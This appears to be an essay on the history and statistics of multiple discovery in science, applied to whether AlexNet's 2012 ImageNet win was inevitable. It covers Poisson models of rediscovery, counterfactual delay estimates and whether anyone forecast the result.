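William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University published a list of 148 multiple discoveries in 1922. Kelly (2010) explains in *Convergence* that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases from 1420 to 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on a single inventor, but that nobody can know of it in advance.

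The theory of multiple discovery was itself discovered more than once. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the Columbia sociologist Merton (1963) traced its main ingredients back about 350 years to Francis Bacon. Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein were among those who came upon it after Bacon.

Two years earlier he had published a larger count of his own, usually given as 264 cases, of which 179 had two finders (doublets) and 51 had three (triplets). The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), puts the total at 261.

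The count came with a bold hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes its central claim, that discoveries with only one finder are therefore the ones "requiring special explanation". Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. Scientists' anxiety about priority was further evidence. As Brooke summarises the argument, they behave as if a rival is close behind, which suggests that many single discoveries would have been multiples if the winner had not got there first.

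But Merton did not think his cases proved that discoveries are inevitable in general. When two people have made the same discovery, it clearly did not need both of them. However, the lists contain only people who succeeded, and nobody knows how many others worked on the same problems and failed. He concluded that inevitability holds only "under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". He had a practical reason for saying so, because funding agencies wanted to stop paying for duplicate research. He warned that if they supported only one or two groups on a hard problem, its solution might no longer be inevitable.

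### How many finders chance would produce

A simple chance model can estimate how many discoveries nobody makes. Suppose 100 people work on a problem, and each has a 0.85% chance of solving it within some period, regardless of how the others do. On average, 0.85 of them will succeed. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.9915 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 43%. When there are many searchers with small chances, only the average matters. The number of finders then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k finders is

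P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here m is the average number of finders, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (1 if k is 0).

The 1961 list leaves out discoveries with one finder or none, but it still allows an estimate of m. Dividing the probability of three finders by the probability of two gives

P(3) / P(2) = (m³/6) / (m²/2) = m/3.

With 51 triplets and 179 doublets, m = 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85. The table shows the rounded results for 1,000 possible discoveries at this value.

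| Finders per discovery | Discoveries | Finders in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 425 | 0 |
| 1 | 364 | 364 |
| 2 | 155 | 311 |
| 3 | 44 | 133 |
| 4 or more | 11 | 47 |
| All | 1,000 | 855 |

Somebody makes 575 of these discoveries, and about 210 of them (37%) have at least two finders. Of the 855 finders, 491 (57%) make a discovery that someone else also makes. The second percentage is higher because it counts finders rather than discoveries, so a discovery with three finders counts three times. Similarly, if a school has one class of 30 pupils and one of 10, the average class has 20 pupils, but the average pupil is in a class of 25.

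The 57% figure is more useful for judging whether a discovery depended on a particular group. In this model, one person's success does not affect anyone else's chances, so if that person had never existed, the others would still have had a 57% chance of making the discovery in the same period.

In this model, a possible discovery has only a 57% chance of being made, even though more than a third of the discoveries people make have a second finder. The other 43% of possible discoveries don't appear in any list because nobody made them. For 95% of possible discoveries to be made, m would have to be 3, and triplets would then be as common as doublets. The 1961 list has three and a half times as many doublets as triplets. In this model, a list made up mostly of doublets is evidence that many discoveries could easily have been missed.

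The calculation also supports the warning about funding. If half the searchers left, m would fall to 0.43, and the chance that anyone made the discovery would fall from 57% to 35%.

The 57% figure also has no clear time limit. Merton counted both near-simultaneous discoveries and cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery made years earlier. A breakthrough is close to inevitable only if it would have come within a stated number of years, and the list does not measure whether it would have.

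### Where the simple model fails

The model predicts about 13 discoveries with four or more finders for every 179 doublets. A list of 264 cases has 34, and a list of 261 would have 31, both more than twice the prediction. The most likely explanation is that m varies between discoveries, though compilers may also have been especially keen to include spectacular cases.

Differences in m can make the average very misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible discoveries concern prominent problems and have an average of three finders, while the other 900 concern obscure ones and have an average of 0.1. People will make about 95 of the prominent discoveries, 80 of them more than once, so a prominent discovery will rarely depend on one person. They will also make about 86 of the obscure ones, but only four of those more than once, so an obscure discovery will nearly always depend on one person. Nearly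 half of the discoveries made will be multiples, yet more than 800 of the 1,000 will remain unmade.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who has worked on such models for decades, argues in a book on scientific creativity that chance is the primary cause of discovery, and that logic, genius and the spirit of the times mainly help or limit its operation. In 1986 he published six computer simulations based on one chance mechanism, to which he added complications such as news of other searchers' successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and larger groups, but they gave different figures for how many possible discoveries nobody makes. So even a perfect list of multiples couldn't confirm the 43% figure, which depends on the simplest version of the model.

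### Counts that include the single discoveries

Lists of examples show that multiple discovery can happen, but not how often it does. Measuring the rate requires starting from a whole population of findings and looking for those that someone else also reached independently. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to do this.

In 1966 a researcher named Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%.

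Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team normally submits its finished model to a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on the same protein, even if one published first. Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds used the American patent office's rulings on which of two applicants had invented something first.

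In *Idea twins* (2020), Michaël Bikard instead inferred that two papers report the same idea when later papers repeatedly cite them side by side in one bracket. His algorithm found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

| Study | Population | Share with a second finder |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | research projects, 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | proteins, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
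| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new technical words, 2007–2011 | 5.6% |
| Bikard | 29.3 million papers | under 0.1% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 6.3 million patents | 0.02% |

The two lowest figures miss many cases. Bikard's algorithm can recognise a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers citing both are available in full text. Most inventors with a rival probably never reach a formal ruling at the patent office. The figure for new words is probably too high, because one author may have used the same word in two papers. Clancy settles on a rate of 2 to 3% for scientific papers.

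In the Poisson model, a share of 2.9% corresponds to an m of about 0.06, which gives a finder a 6% chance of having a rival. The 1961 list gave 57%, almost ten times as much. Part of the difference must come from time, since a list can include rediscoveries made long afterwards, while Hill and Stein counted teams that overlapped. Part of it comes from importance, since the classic lists are full of famous discoveries, which tend to be ones that many people were trying to make. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with two separate discoveries received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

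### From a rate to a waiting time

Clancy uses these rates to estimate roughly how likely it is that someone else would have made the same discovery. If a scientist abandons an idea and each year there is a 2% chance that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.98 to the 20th power, or 67%. At 3% a year it is 54%, and at 10% a year it is 12%.

He concludes that the most important ideas usually have other potential discoverers, while the details often do not. This seems broadly right, but he assumed the 10% for an important idea rather than measuring it. He also kept the yearly chance constant. In 2011 and 2012, graphics cards were getting faster and more researchers were learning to program them, so a constant rate probably understates the chance of rediscovery.

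Wars provide a more direct test, because they can stop news of a discovery from reaching people who might make it independently. After the First World War began, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects until the war ended. If discoveries were simply waiting to be made, they should have kept finding the same things.

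Something similar happened in mathematics during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, he learned that they had done a great deal of work on such problems. This is only one anecdote, and the most important Soviet results may have reached American mathematicians anyway. But it shows that a large, well-funded community can lack useful knowledge for decades after another has found it.

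Clancy thinks a discovery is most likely to have no second finder when its importance becomes clear only afterwards. AlexNet partly fits this description. Everyone in the ImageNet contest could see that a much lower error rate would be valuable, so many people were working towards it. The value of training a large convolutional network on labels alone was much less obvious, and no team had entered a deep network before 2012. Counting everyone who wanted to win the contest would therefore give far too high an m for the method that won.

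### What counts as the same discovery

The oldest objection to the lists is that they are vague about how similar two findings must be to count as the same discovery. Bikard recalls in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge that critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for this. The five steamboat inventors count as one case because each built a steam-driven boat, but a historian counting only commercially successful steamboats would list fewer. If a stricter judge rejected a third of all claimed finders at random, m would fall from 0.85 to 0.57, and a remaining finder's chance of having a rival would fall from 57% to 43%.

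Bikard answers this by leaving the decision to other scientists in the field. If they keep citing two papers together for the same point, the papers are interchangeable for at least that purpose. The pairs he found also had similar wording and close publication dates, and many appeared back to back in the same journal issue. Bikard hopes a list of thousands of such pairs will revive research the early criticism may have held back.

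This objection applies strongly to Lugano and Toronto, because the number of finders changes with the description of the discovery.

| Description of the discovery | Groups by the end of September 2012 |
|---|---|
| A CNN trained on labels matches or beats people at reading small road signs | Lugano, New York |
| A GPU-trained CNN wins a computer vision contest | Lugano, Toronto |
| A CNN wins a contest on large photographs in 1,000 categories | Toronto |

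The New York group belongs in the first row only because of its score in the online stage of the traffic-sign contest. The New York and Lugano groups are the clearest doublet in this history, because they worked on the same images in the same weeks and nearly tied in that stage.

The choice between the second and third descriptions should depend on which result changed what other researchers did, not on whether someone wants to show that AlexNet was redundant (the second) or unique (the third). Computer vision researchers adopted CNNs after the ImageNet contest, not after the traffic-sign contest. This favours the third description, which leaves Toronto as the only finder. Lugano should not be counted as a second finder of the ImageNet result, though its success shows that another group had most of the method.

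A repeated discovery can still be useful. Merton pointed out that a published finding may go unnoticed until somebody makes it again, so each repetition increases the chance that other scientists will take it up. The results from Lugano and Toronto are a good example if they count as one discovery, because CNNs had won contests for a year before most computer vision researchers paid attention.

### Borrowing between finders

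Anyone who counts multiples assumes that the finders worked independently, which is often hard to check. Scientists' own accounts are not always reliable. Merton found so many denials of interest in priority that he came to expect a biography containing one to probably describe a priority battle a few pages later. One biographer called the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to priority, but about twenty pages later the biography includes a letter in which Halsted says that he "anticipated all of Schleich's work by about six years (or five)" in the use of cocaine as an anaesthetic.

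Borrowing is a serious problem for counts based on patents. Clancy estimates that later applicants reinvent at most 8% of patented inventions within ten years, but some of them may have read the earlier patent and failed to make their own version different enough. When the American patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it had granted the patent, the number of applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15%. The drop should have been much larger if most of the overlap came from inventors who couldn't have known about each other's work.

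This objection applies less to the protein database, because its models stay confidential until publication. Two teams may still have had the same teachers, tools and textbooks, but according to the theory, multiples arise from this kind of shared background, which is different from borrowing. The groups in Lugano, New York and Toronto all built on LeCun's networks of the 1980s and 1990s, but they can still count as independent discoverers of something later.

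The Lugano group's 2011 networks could not have depended on AlexNet because they came before it. The Toronto group was less independent, since its researchers had read the Lugano reports before writing their own, though their program was older than those reports.

### Rivals who stop

The previous objections suggest that the lists contain too many multiples, but the lists may also contain too few, because researchers often drop a project when someone else publishes the result. Suppose that, after a discovery, the next group would need two more years on average, but stops after three months when it hears of the first success. If the waiting time is exponentially distributed, the second group will finish before hearing the news in only about 12% of cases. Without the news, it would have finished within five years in about 92% of cases. A discovery can therefore be close to inevitable even if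 doublets are rare.

Some rivals also go uncounted because nobody notices them. Kolata (2006), in *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered*, describes a paper showing that a random investor who bought and held shares could do better than professional stock pickers. The researchers later learned that others had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s, apparently without realising it wasn't new.

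Hill and Stein's data reduce the problem, because a team that has already deposited its protein model stays in the database even if it loses the race. Most of these losing teams still publish, and their papers receive only about 20% fewer citations than the winners' papers. But the database doesn't include teams that gave up before finishing a model.

This objection is particularly strong in AlexNet's case. Other researchers were using Toronto's program within months of the contest, so any group that would have reached the result independently in 2013 or 2014 had very little time to do so before it could copy AlexNet. The lack of a second independent success on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that nobody else could have managed it.

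### Who makes the list

People who compile lists of simultaneous discoveries search specifically for them, especially among famous discoveries, and historians rarely study forgotten discoveries that were made only once. Studies of whole fields avoid this bias, and their much lower rates suggest that it is large. But most of the papers, proteins and patents in those studies were not important, so the classic lists could still be right about important discoveries. For a result as prominent as AlexNet's, the true rate of multiple discovery is probably well above 3%, but these studies don't establish how far above.

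The same bias affects the history of neural networks. After AlexNet became famous, researchers searched decades of older work for its components. Such a search will turn up partial forerunners for almost any well-known invention, so finding them for AlexNet is weaker evidence than it may seem that the breakthrough was inevitable.

Failed attempts are harder to find. Google's labels-only network of 2011 is on record only because it served as a control in a pre-training experiment. Other groups may have tried something similar, got a poor result and published nothing. Without a count of those attempts, nobody can calculate an m for AlexNet.

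## Would the breakthrough have come without AlexNet?

Counts of multiple discoveries don't provide a rate for a result like AlexNet's. The alternative is to start from the circumstances of 2012, remove one group or resource at a time, and estimate how much longer the result would have taken. There seems to be no published estimate of this delay in years. Recent textbooks list causes instead. *Learning to Play* (2026), for example, attributes the deep learning breakthrough to three developments that occurred together and suggests free, high-quality software as a possible fourth.

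### Three events with separate dates

"The breakthrough" can mean any of three events. In September 2012, a CNN beat hand-designed features on large photographs in the ImageNet contest. Over the next year or two, computer vision researchers switched to deep networks. Technology companies began to invest heavily in deep learning, and within months of the contest Google bought the Toronto researchers' company for $44 million, according to Understanding AI.

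Veteran computer vision researchers remained unconvinced when Krizhevsky presented the contest result in Florence in October 2012, according to Hsu. AlexNet had won by about ten percentage points, and a narrower win would probably have persuaded people more slowly.

Speech recognition also gave companies a reason to invest in neural networks. In an interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), Hinton recalled that two of his students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, had used neural networks to improve speech recognition in 2009. Their network replaced only the part of the system that interprets the sound, and it was only slightly better than the existing technology. By 2012 Google had built the method into Android phones. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that these successes received far less attention than the one in image classification. Even so, they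 would have brought some industrial investment without AlexNet.

### The argument for near-inevitability

The case that AlexNet was dispensable can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. By 2012, several groups had a method that could have produced the result.
2. They had developed it independently.
3. They were aiming at the same thing.
4. When several independent groups have a working method and the same aim, losing one of them causes no long delay.

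It would follow that without AlexNet, another group would soon have done the same.

Philosophers of science have a related debate about whether scientific results are inevitable or contingent. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, Hacking (2000) asked whether, if an investigation's results are correct, any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject would at least imply the same results. For AlexNet, the answer is almost certainly yes, because anyone who trained a similar network on ImageNet would have found that it beat hand-designed features, as the groups that copied it in 2013 did.

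But Hacking's question assumes that somebody investigates and succeeds. *Measure for Measure* presents multiple discoveries as instances of the inevitability he described, though they support it only under that assumption. When two people independently find the same result, this shows that the result doesn't depend on who looks for it, but not that anyone else would have looked.

The answer also depends on the length of time considered. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026), which is about how mathematical concepts develop, points out that something can be contingent over a limited period but not over an unlimited one. If history were rerun many times from 2011 without the Toronto group, a CNN would have won on large photographs in more of the runs by 2015 than by 2013, and in nearly all of them by 2030. Krizhevsky and colleagues give the reason in their 2017 prologue,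 arguing that learning beats hand-engineering on complicated tasks when there is enough data and computation.

Hinton made this kind of long-run claim in an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*. He said that he, Bengio and LeCun all knew neural networks "were ultimately going to be the answer". He was speaking after the networks had succeeded, and he gave no date, whereas the argument above depends on a result within a few years.

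### How many groups could have won

The premise that several groups had the method is stronger than a comparison with AlexNet suggests. A rival only had to beat the best hand-designed entry, not match AlexNet, and a single AlexNet would have beaten that entry by almost eight points.

New York and Lugano each had much of the method already, and both could have added dropout in time for the 2013 contest.

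A rival still needed several things at once. Sara Hooker of Google Research, in *The Hardware Lottery*, applies what she calls the Anna Karenina principle to computer science: a breakthrough needs many conditions to be right, and a single missing one is enough to prevent it. Suppose a group needed a fast program, a remedy for overfitting, a willingness to train on labels alone and a skilled programmer with a year to spare. If it had a 70% chance of meeting each condition in a given year, its chance of meeting all four was

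0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24.

Four such groups would have had about a two-in-three chance that at least one succeeded in the first year. The chance that all four failed three years in a row would be under 4%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a result can be likely within a few years even if each group is more likely to fail than succeed in any given year.

### Whether the rivals could fail together

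That calculation treats each group's failure as separate from the others'. The groups were independent in that they had written their own programs and did not need one another's results, but the argument depends more on whether a single cause could have held them all back.

One such cause was the belief in unsupervised pre-training. Suppose this belief was equally likely to be strong or weak, and each group's chance of success per year was 10% if it was strong and 38% if it was weak. The average is still 24%, but the chance that all four groups fail for three years rises from under 4% to about 14%. Adding groups reduces that risk less because a strong belief slows all of them at once.

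The Lugano group did not share the belief, which made it a useful potential substitute for Toronto. But both groups depended on Nvidia's cards, and Lugano would also have needed ImageNet to produce this particular result. Having several groups would not have helped if either the cards or ImageNet had been missing.

### Whether they had the same aim

The weakest of the four premises is that the research groups had a common aim. In 2012 the Lugano, New York and Google groups were each pursuing something else, and only the Toronto group was training a CNN on ImageNet's labels.

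Research groups can change their aims quickly, though. ImageNet was public, and Google had already used it. LeCun had as much reason as Hinton to want a result that would convince the sceptics. It seems more likely that one of these groups would have turned to ImageNet by 2014 than that one was about to do so in 2012.

The argument therefore fails if "soon" means within months and becomes fairly persuasive if it means within about three years. In *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, Aylward recommends making local claims like this one, about a single result, instead of defending contingency or inevitability for science as a whole. He also rejects the demand that contingentists "put up or shut up" by producing an alternative science that works equally well. Someone who doubts that AlexNet was inevitable likewise only needs to show that the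 same method could easily have arrived years later, and doesn't have to describe a different way of recognising photographs.

### Hardware, data or engineering

People who explain AlexNet's success disagree about which condition was hardest to replace. Schmidhuber holds that the important task was to speed up known techniques with GPUs. On this view, the result was mainly a matter of time, because GPUs were improving anyway. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy argues similarly in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that LeCun would have recognised AlexNet's architecture and training method in 1989, and that computing infrastructure and software have limited progress for decades. He is inclined to credit the thousands of engineers who built that infrastructure and software.

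A limit shows how early a result could come, but it does not ensure that anyone will reach it that early. Skill could matter too, and Schmidhuber's own figures can be used to estimate how much. He writes that computing was about 100 times more expensive in 2011 than in 2021. If the price fell steadily, it fell tenfold in five years. Toronto's program was roughly ten times as efficient as Lugano's, so a group with a program like Lugano's could have made up the difference by waiting five years for cheaper hardware, buying more cards or improving the program. Improving the program would have required the kind of engineering that Schmidhuber's account does not emphasize.

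Besides writing fast code, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu. Understanding AI credits Hinton, ImageNet leader Fei-Fei Li and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang with pursuing unpopular ideas, and says AlexNet could not have succeeded without ImageNet or CUDA. The argument that AlexNet needed these resources is convincing, but it is less clear that it needed these particular people, since someone else might have supplied the same resources later.

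Hooker argues that research ideas can win because they suit the available hardware, not because they are better than the alternatives. She calls this a hardware lottery and describes the use of gaming chips for neural networks as a "hardware fluke". *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) goes further, calling machine learning's path "in many senses arbitrary" and partly a product of such lotteries.

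The hardware lottery could make AlexNet seem either more or less inevitable. Cheap GPUs depended on the market for video games, which had nothing to do with image recognition. But once they existed, they favoured methods built on matrix multiplication, and CNNs were among the best placed to benefit. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the lottery "double-edged" and uses AlexNet as an example of hardware speeding up research by concentrating effort on what it can run well. Schmidhuber's account of why the result was likely once GPUs were available is compatible with Hooker's account of why their availability was partly luck.

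### The estimated delays

*Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2013) distinguishes claims of contingency partly by which elements of science they concern and what those elements depend on. The table below makes the same distinctions for the breakthrough. Each row is a case in which one thing is missing and the rest of history is unchanged, and the columns give the delay to each of the three events, in years.

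| Removed | CNN wins on large photographs | Vision researchers switch | Industry invests heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto's 2012 entry | 1–3 | 1–4 | 0–2 |
| Lugano's work | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| ImageNet contest, photographs still available | 0–1 | 1–3 | 0–1 |
| ImageNet contest and photographs | 2–5 | 2–6 | 0–3 |
| Cheap programmable GPUs | 2–8 | 3–9 | 1–5 |

The ranges are judgements based on the evidence below. Each should have about an 80% chance of containing the true delay.

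### No Toronto entry in 2012

This scenario removes all of Toronto's ImageNet experiments, including those in its dropout paper, but keeps the dropout method itself, Krizhevsky's program for small images and the group's speech research. A rival who read about dropout in July 2012 and needed a year, as Krizhevsky had, would have been ready for the autumn 2013 contest. Because the contest was annual, narrowly missing the deadline would have delayed the win to 2014.

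Without AlexNet, the New York group would most likely have made the breakthrough, because it had most of the techniques and had worked with a large image collection. Entries based on hand-designed features barely improved from 2011 to 2012, so even a mediocre CNN could have won in 2013. If the New York group and Google had first spent another year or two on pre-training, a CNN might not have won until 2015.

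Vision researchers could have taken even longer to switch to convolutional networks. A first win by two or three points would have looked like ordinary progress, and reviewers were familiar with hand-designed features. *Should attention be all we need?* argues that the difficulty of changing methods makes machine learning strongly path-dependent, since each decision to stay with the current approach makes staying easier the next time. But most of the field switched within a year or two after 2012, so changing methods cannot have been very hard once the evidence was clear.

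Industrial investment would have been delayed the least, because Google was already using neural networks for speech and had built a large cluster to train them. Google might have spent less on vision at first.

Without the whole Toronto group, the delay would have been longer, because other researchers would also have lacked dropout, Krizhevsky's software, the CIFAR-10 dataset and the 2009 speech result. A reasonable estimate is that the first CNN win would then have come two to five years later. Even five years is shorter than the longest estimates of how long hand-designed features would have needed to reach AlexNet's error rate.

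### No Lugano work

AlexNet's code and components did not depend on Lugano's, so Toronto would probably have entered the ImageNet contest in 2012 anyway. Lugano's wins in other contests may have made training on labels alone seem more promising, and without that encouragement the project might have started a few months later. Because ImageNet was held once a year, starting a few months later could have delayed the entry by a full year, so the range extends to one year.

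Schmidhuber writes that the Lugano group's paper at the July 2012 computer vision conference helped spread the word. The ImageNet result came about two months later and had a far larger effect, so it is unclear what the paper would have achieved alone. He also reports "tremendous interest from industry" from 2011, including the project with ArcelorMittal on steel defects. Without the Lugano group, that project would presumably have come later, but the large technology companies had other reasons to invest.

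The loss would have been greater in medical imaging, especially for tracing nerve cells. Even there, a delay of more than two years seems unlikely, because other groups were also applying CNNs to tissue images.

### No ImageNet contest

If Li's team had published the ImageNet photographs without organising a contest, the first result would have come at about the same time. The Toronto team could still have trained on the photographs and compared its error rate with published results, as it did with an older selection of ImageNet categories.

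Without the ImageNet contest, persuading other researchers would have been harder. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how the contest came to serve as computer vision's measure of progress, and says the field adopted techniques such as dropout because they improved results on ImageNet. Without common rules and hidden test labels, sceptics could have questioned each comparison, and newcomers would have had no obvious target. Other groups could still have repeated the experiment with Toronto's free program, and a delay of one to three years allows time for that.

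Without the photographs, the first result would have come later. Li's project could easily have failed. Understanding AI recounts that a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that hired undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the images. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, reduced this to two years, but the project still strained her laboratory's finances.

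Mechanical Turk was available to everyone, so another team could have built a collection like ImageNet. If it had started in 2012, two years of labelling and a year of network training would have produced the result in 2015, three years late. The delay could have been as long as five years, because few researchers believed that so many photographs would help. It could have been as short as two if a company with its own image collection had moved faster, or if another team had begun before 2012.

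### No cheap programmable GPUs

CUDA's position was precarious, according to Understanding AI's history. Investors disliked it, Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, and CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. If Nvidia had never released CUDA but had continued to sell graphics cards, researchers could have kept programming them with drawing commands, as Microsoft's team did in 2006. That would have been slower and more laborious, but Krizhevsky was an exceptionally good GPU programmer. The absence of CUDA alone might have delayed the breakthrough by one to four years.

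The estimate in the table is for a world without cheap programmable GPUs. One ordinary processor would have needed more than a year to train AlexNet, but a thousand of them, even at a tenth of their combined speed, could have done it in about four days. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores to train its 2012 network, which learned to recognise cats. Google could therefore have trained a network like AlexNet without GPUs if it had known what to build.

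The main difficulty was finding the design, which took Krizhevsky a year of trial runs. Hardly any university could have given a student a thousand processors for that long. Hooker contrasts Google's network with one published a year later that solved the same task using four GPUs and two processor cores. GPUs let many more people experiment. Without them, the search would have been left to a few large companies, at least one of which was pursuing pre-training.

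For a student with a home computer, ordinary processors would have had to become about 35 times faster at the same price. That would have taken five to eight years at the Lugano group's estimate of 100- to 1,000-fold growth per decade. The estimate may partly reflect the rise of GPUs, in which case ordinary processors alone would have needed longer.

Companies could also have built special chips for neural networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that although hardware guides research, researchers can direct the design of hardware. According to Hooker, a new generation of chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. A company would have needed good evidence before spending that much, and without GPUs the evidence would have had to come from an expensive cluster. If Google had obtained that evidence by 2014, it could have had its own chips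 by 2016 or 2017. Hooker warns that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so the estimate without GPUs has the widest range.

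## Was the breakthrough predictable?

If Toronto had stayed out of the 2012 contest, a CNN would probably have won on large photographs within about three years. That estimate relies on facts nobody had collected in 2012, such as which groups had fast programs and what each was working on, so it doesn't show that anyone predicted the result.

X-rays are a clear example of a discovery that was bound to happen but still astonished most physicists. Wilhelm Röntgen noticed them in November 1895 while experimenting with a cathode-ray tube, a glass tube with most of the air pumped out and a current running through it. Physics laboratories across Europe and America owned such tubes, which had been giving off X-rays for years. In 1890 the Philadelphia physicist Arthur Goodspeed had even made an X-ray photograph by accident, but he understood what it was only after Röntgen's announcement. With so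 many tubes in use, somebody else would surely have noticed the rays before long.

To predict AlexNet, a forecaster would have had to say that a CNN would beat hand-designed features on large photographs, and roughly when. General confidence in neural networks would not have been enough.

### Statements from before the result

The 2012 ImageNet competition stopped accepting entries on 30 September and sent participants preliminary results on 8 October. Until then, only the Toronto group had much idea of how well its network would do.

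The Lugano group made the boldest claims. In February 2012, Cireşan and colleagues wrote that their networks could match people at reading digits and traffic signs, which traditional methods could not do. On 12 March, *Fast Deep Neural Nets Excel in Visual Pattern Recognition Competitions* (Schmidhuber, 2012) listed three new records and seven first places. Three of the seven were handwriting contests from 2009, which his group had won with a different kind of network. Both documents describe past successes and contain no forecast about large photographs. The group had come closer to a forecast in 2010, when it suggested that hardware might matter more than algorithms and estimated how quickly computing was getting cheaper, but it didn't use this to predict a date.

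In lecture slides from July, LeCun (2010) called deep supervised learning hard, but added that backpropagation worked well for convolutional networks, for reasons researchers could not yet explain theoretically. He also noted that wide, shallow networks have too many weights unless constrained. Dropout later reduced a similar problem in AlexNet's fully connected layers. LeCun clearly trusted the method, but he did not predict in the slides when it would outperform other methods on photographs.

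He showed the same confidence in his complaint to CVPR about the reviews of his group's paper, though he described the complaint only later. But he also threatened to steer his students away from the conference, which would have been odd if he had expected it to embrace CNNs within a year or two. He may simply have been angry.

No dated forecast of this kind by Hinton or Bengio seems to be on record. Hinton's remark that all three men "knew" neural networks would be the answer, which Deep Dojo quotes, came after the success. A 2011 conversation with Jitendra Malik is better evidence. Hinton asked Malik, a sceptic, to name a test, so he presumably expected to pass it, and Malik pointed him to ImageNet. Hinton had rejected PASCAL, which had about 20,000 images in 20 classes, as too small, according to *Who's who of deep learning*, a set of University of Washington course slides. The slides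 retell the conversation second-hand and give no date by which either man expected a network to succeed. Hinton also resisted training on ImageNet's labels at first, so he had more confidence in neural networks generally than in the method that won.

Sutskever came closest to a correct forecast. By later accounts, he realised in 2011 that Krizhevsky's program could solve ImageNet, and the group spent a year acting on that belief. He had the advantage of working alongside Krizhevsky. Outsiders got their first strong hint in July 2012, less than three months before the contest deadline, when the Toronto group's dropout paper reported experiments on ImageNet.

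### How the sceptics remember it

Most of the evidence about other vision researchers comes from later recollections. McLellan (2017), in *Deep Understanding, Not Just Deep Vision*, reports a talk in which Malik said that in 2010 he had thought neural networks were over-hyped. Conferences used to invite him onto panels to argue against neural networks. Such panels suggest that the idea of neural networks winning was already familiar, even if many researchers rejected it.

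Others had barely followed neural networks. One vision researcher told CVPR Daily, a conference newsletter, that when they started their PhD the earlier wave of neural networks was dying, and they heard that the networks did not work and were best left alone. The researcher took this advice, learned very little about them, and experienced 2012 as "a major tsunami". In Computer Vision News (2018), Roy Davies called the research that continued after the 1990s "a sort of underground movement, almost invisible to many people". The survey *Deep Nets* (2018) describes the vision community as "fairly skeptical" until AlexNet.

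*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) includes an anonymous vision researcher's account of the October 2012 workshop where Krizhevsky presented the result. The researcher recalls that leading figures protested that this could not work, and that somebody asked whether the network could cope if the image moved. LeCun answered, then told Fei-Fei Li that these were the same models he had developed in the 1980s. The researcher gets some details wrong, putting Toronto's error at 17% and crediting Hinton with "huge machines", when AlexNet had trained on two gaming cards. The general impression of shock is more reliable. Hsu also reports that veterans were unconvinced, while LeCun called the result a turning point. If experienced researchers doubted the result after seeing it, few of them can have expected it.

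Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. The sceptics' recollections run against this bias because the sceptics admit they were wrong. Their accounts are therefore more believable than Hinton's memory of having known all along, although people can also exaggerate their astonishment when they retell a story.

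### What an outsider could have worked out

The Lugano report of February 2012 gave its readers good reason to take CNNs seriously. Cireşan and colleagues had cut the lowest previous error by 26 to 72% on six benchmarks covering digits, Chinese characters, traffic signs, toys and small photographs. On a seventh, of handwritten digits and Latin letters, they reported improvements of 30 to 80%. They changed the design little from one benchmark to the next, whereas a single hand-designed system would have struggled to do well on all of them.

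The network had already learned from almost a million images of Chinese characters in 3,755 categories, so the size of ImageNet was not an obstacle in itself. Results on the toy pictures suggested that more data would help. When the group trained on 291,600 of them instead of 58,320 and doubled the number of maps, the average error of a single network fell from 4.72% to 3.40%. Because the group made both changes at once, the figures don't separate the effect of more data from that of a larger network.

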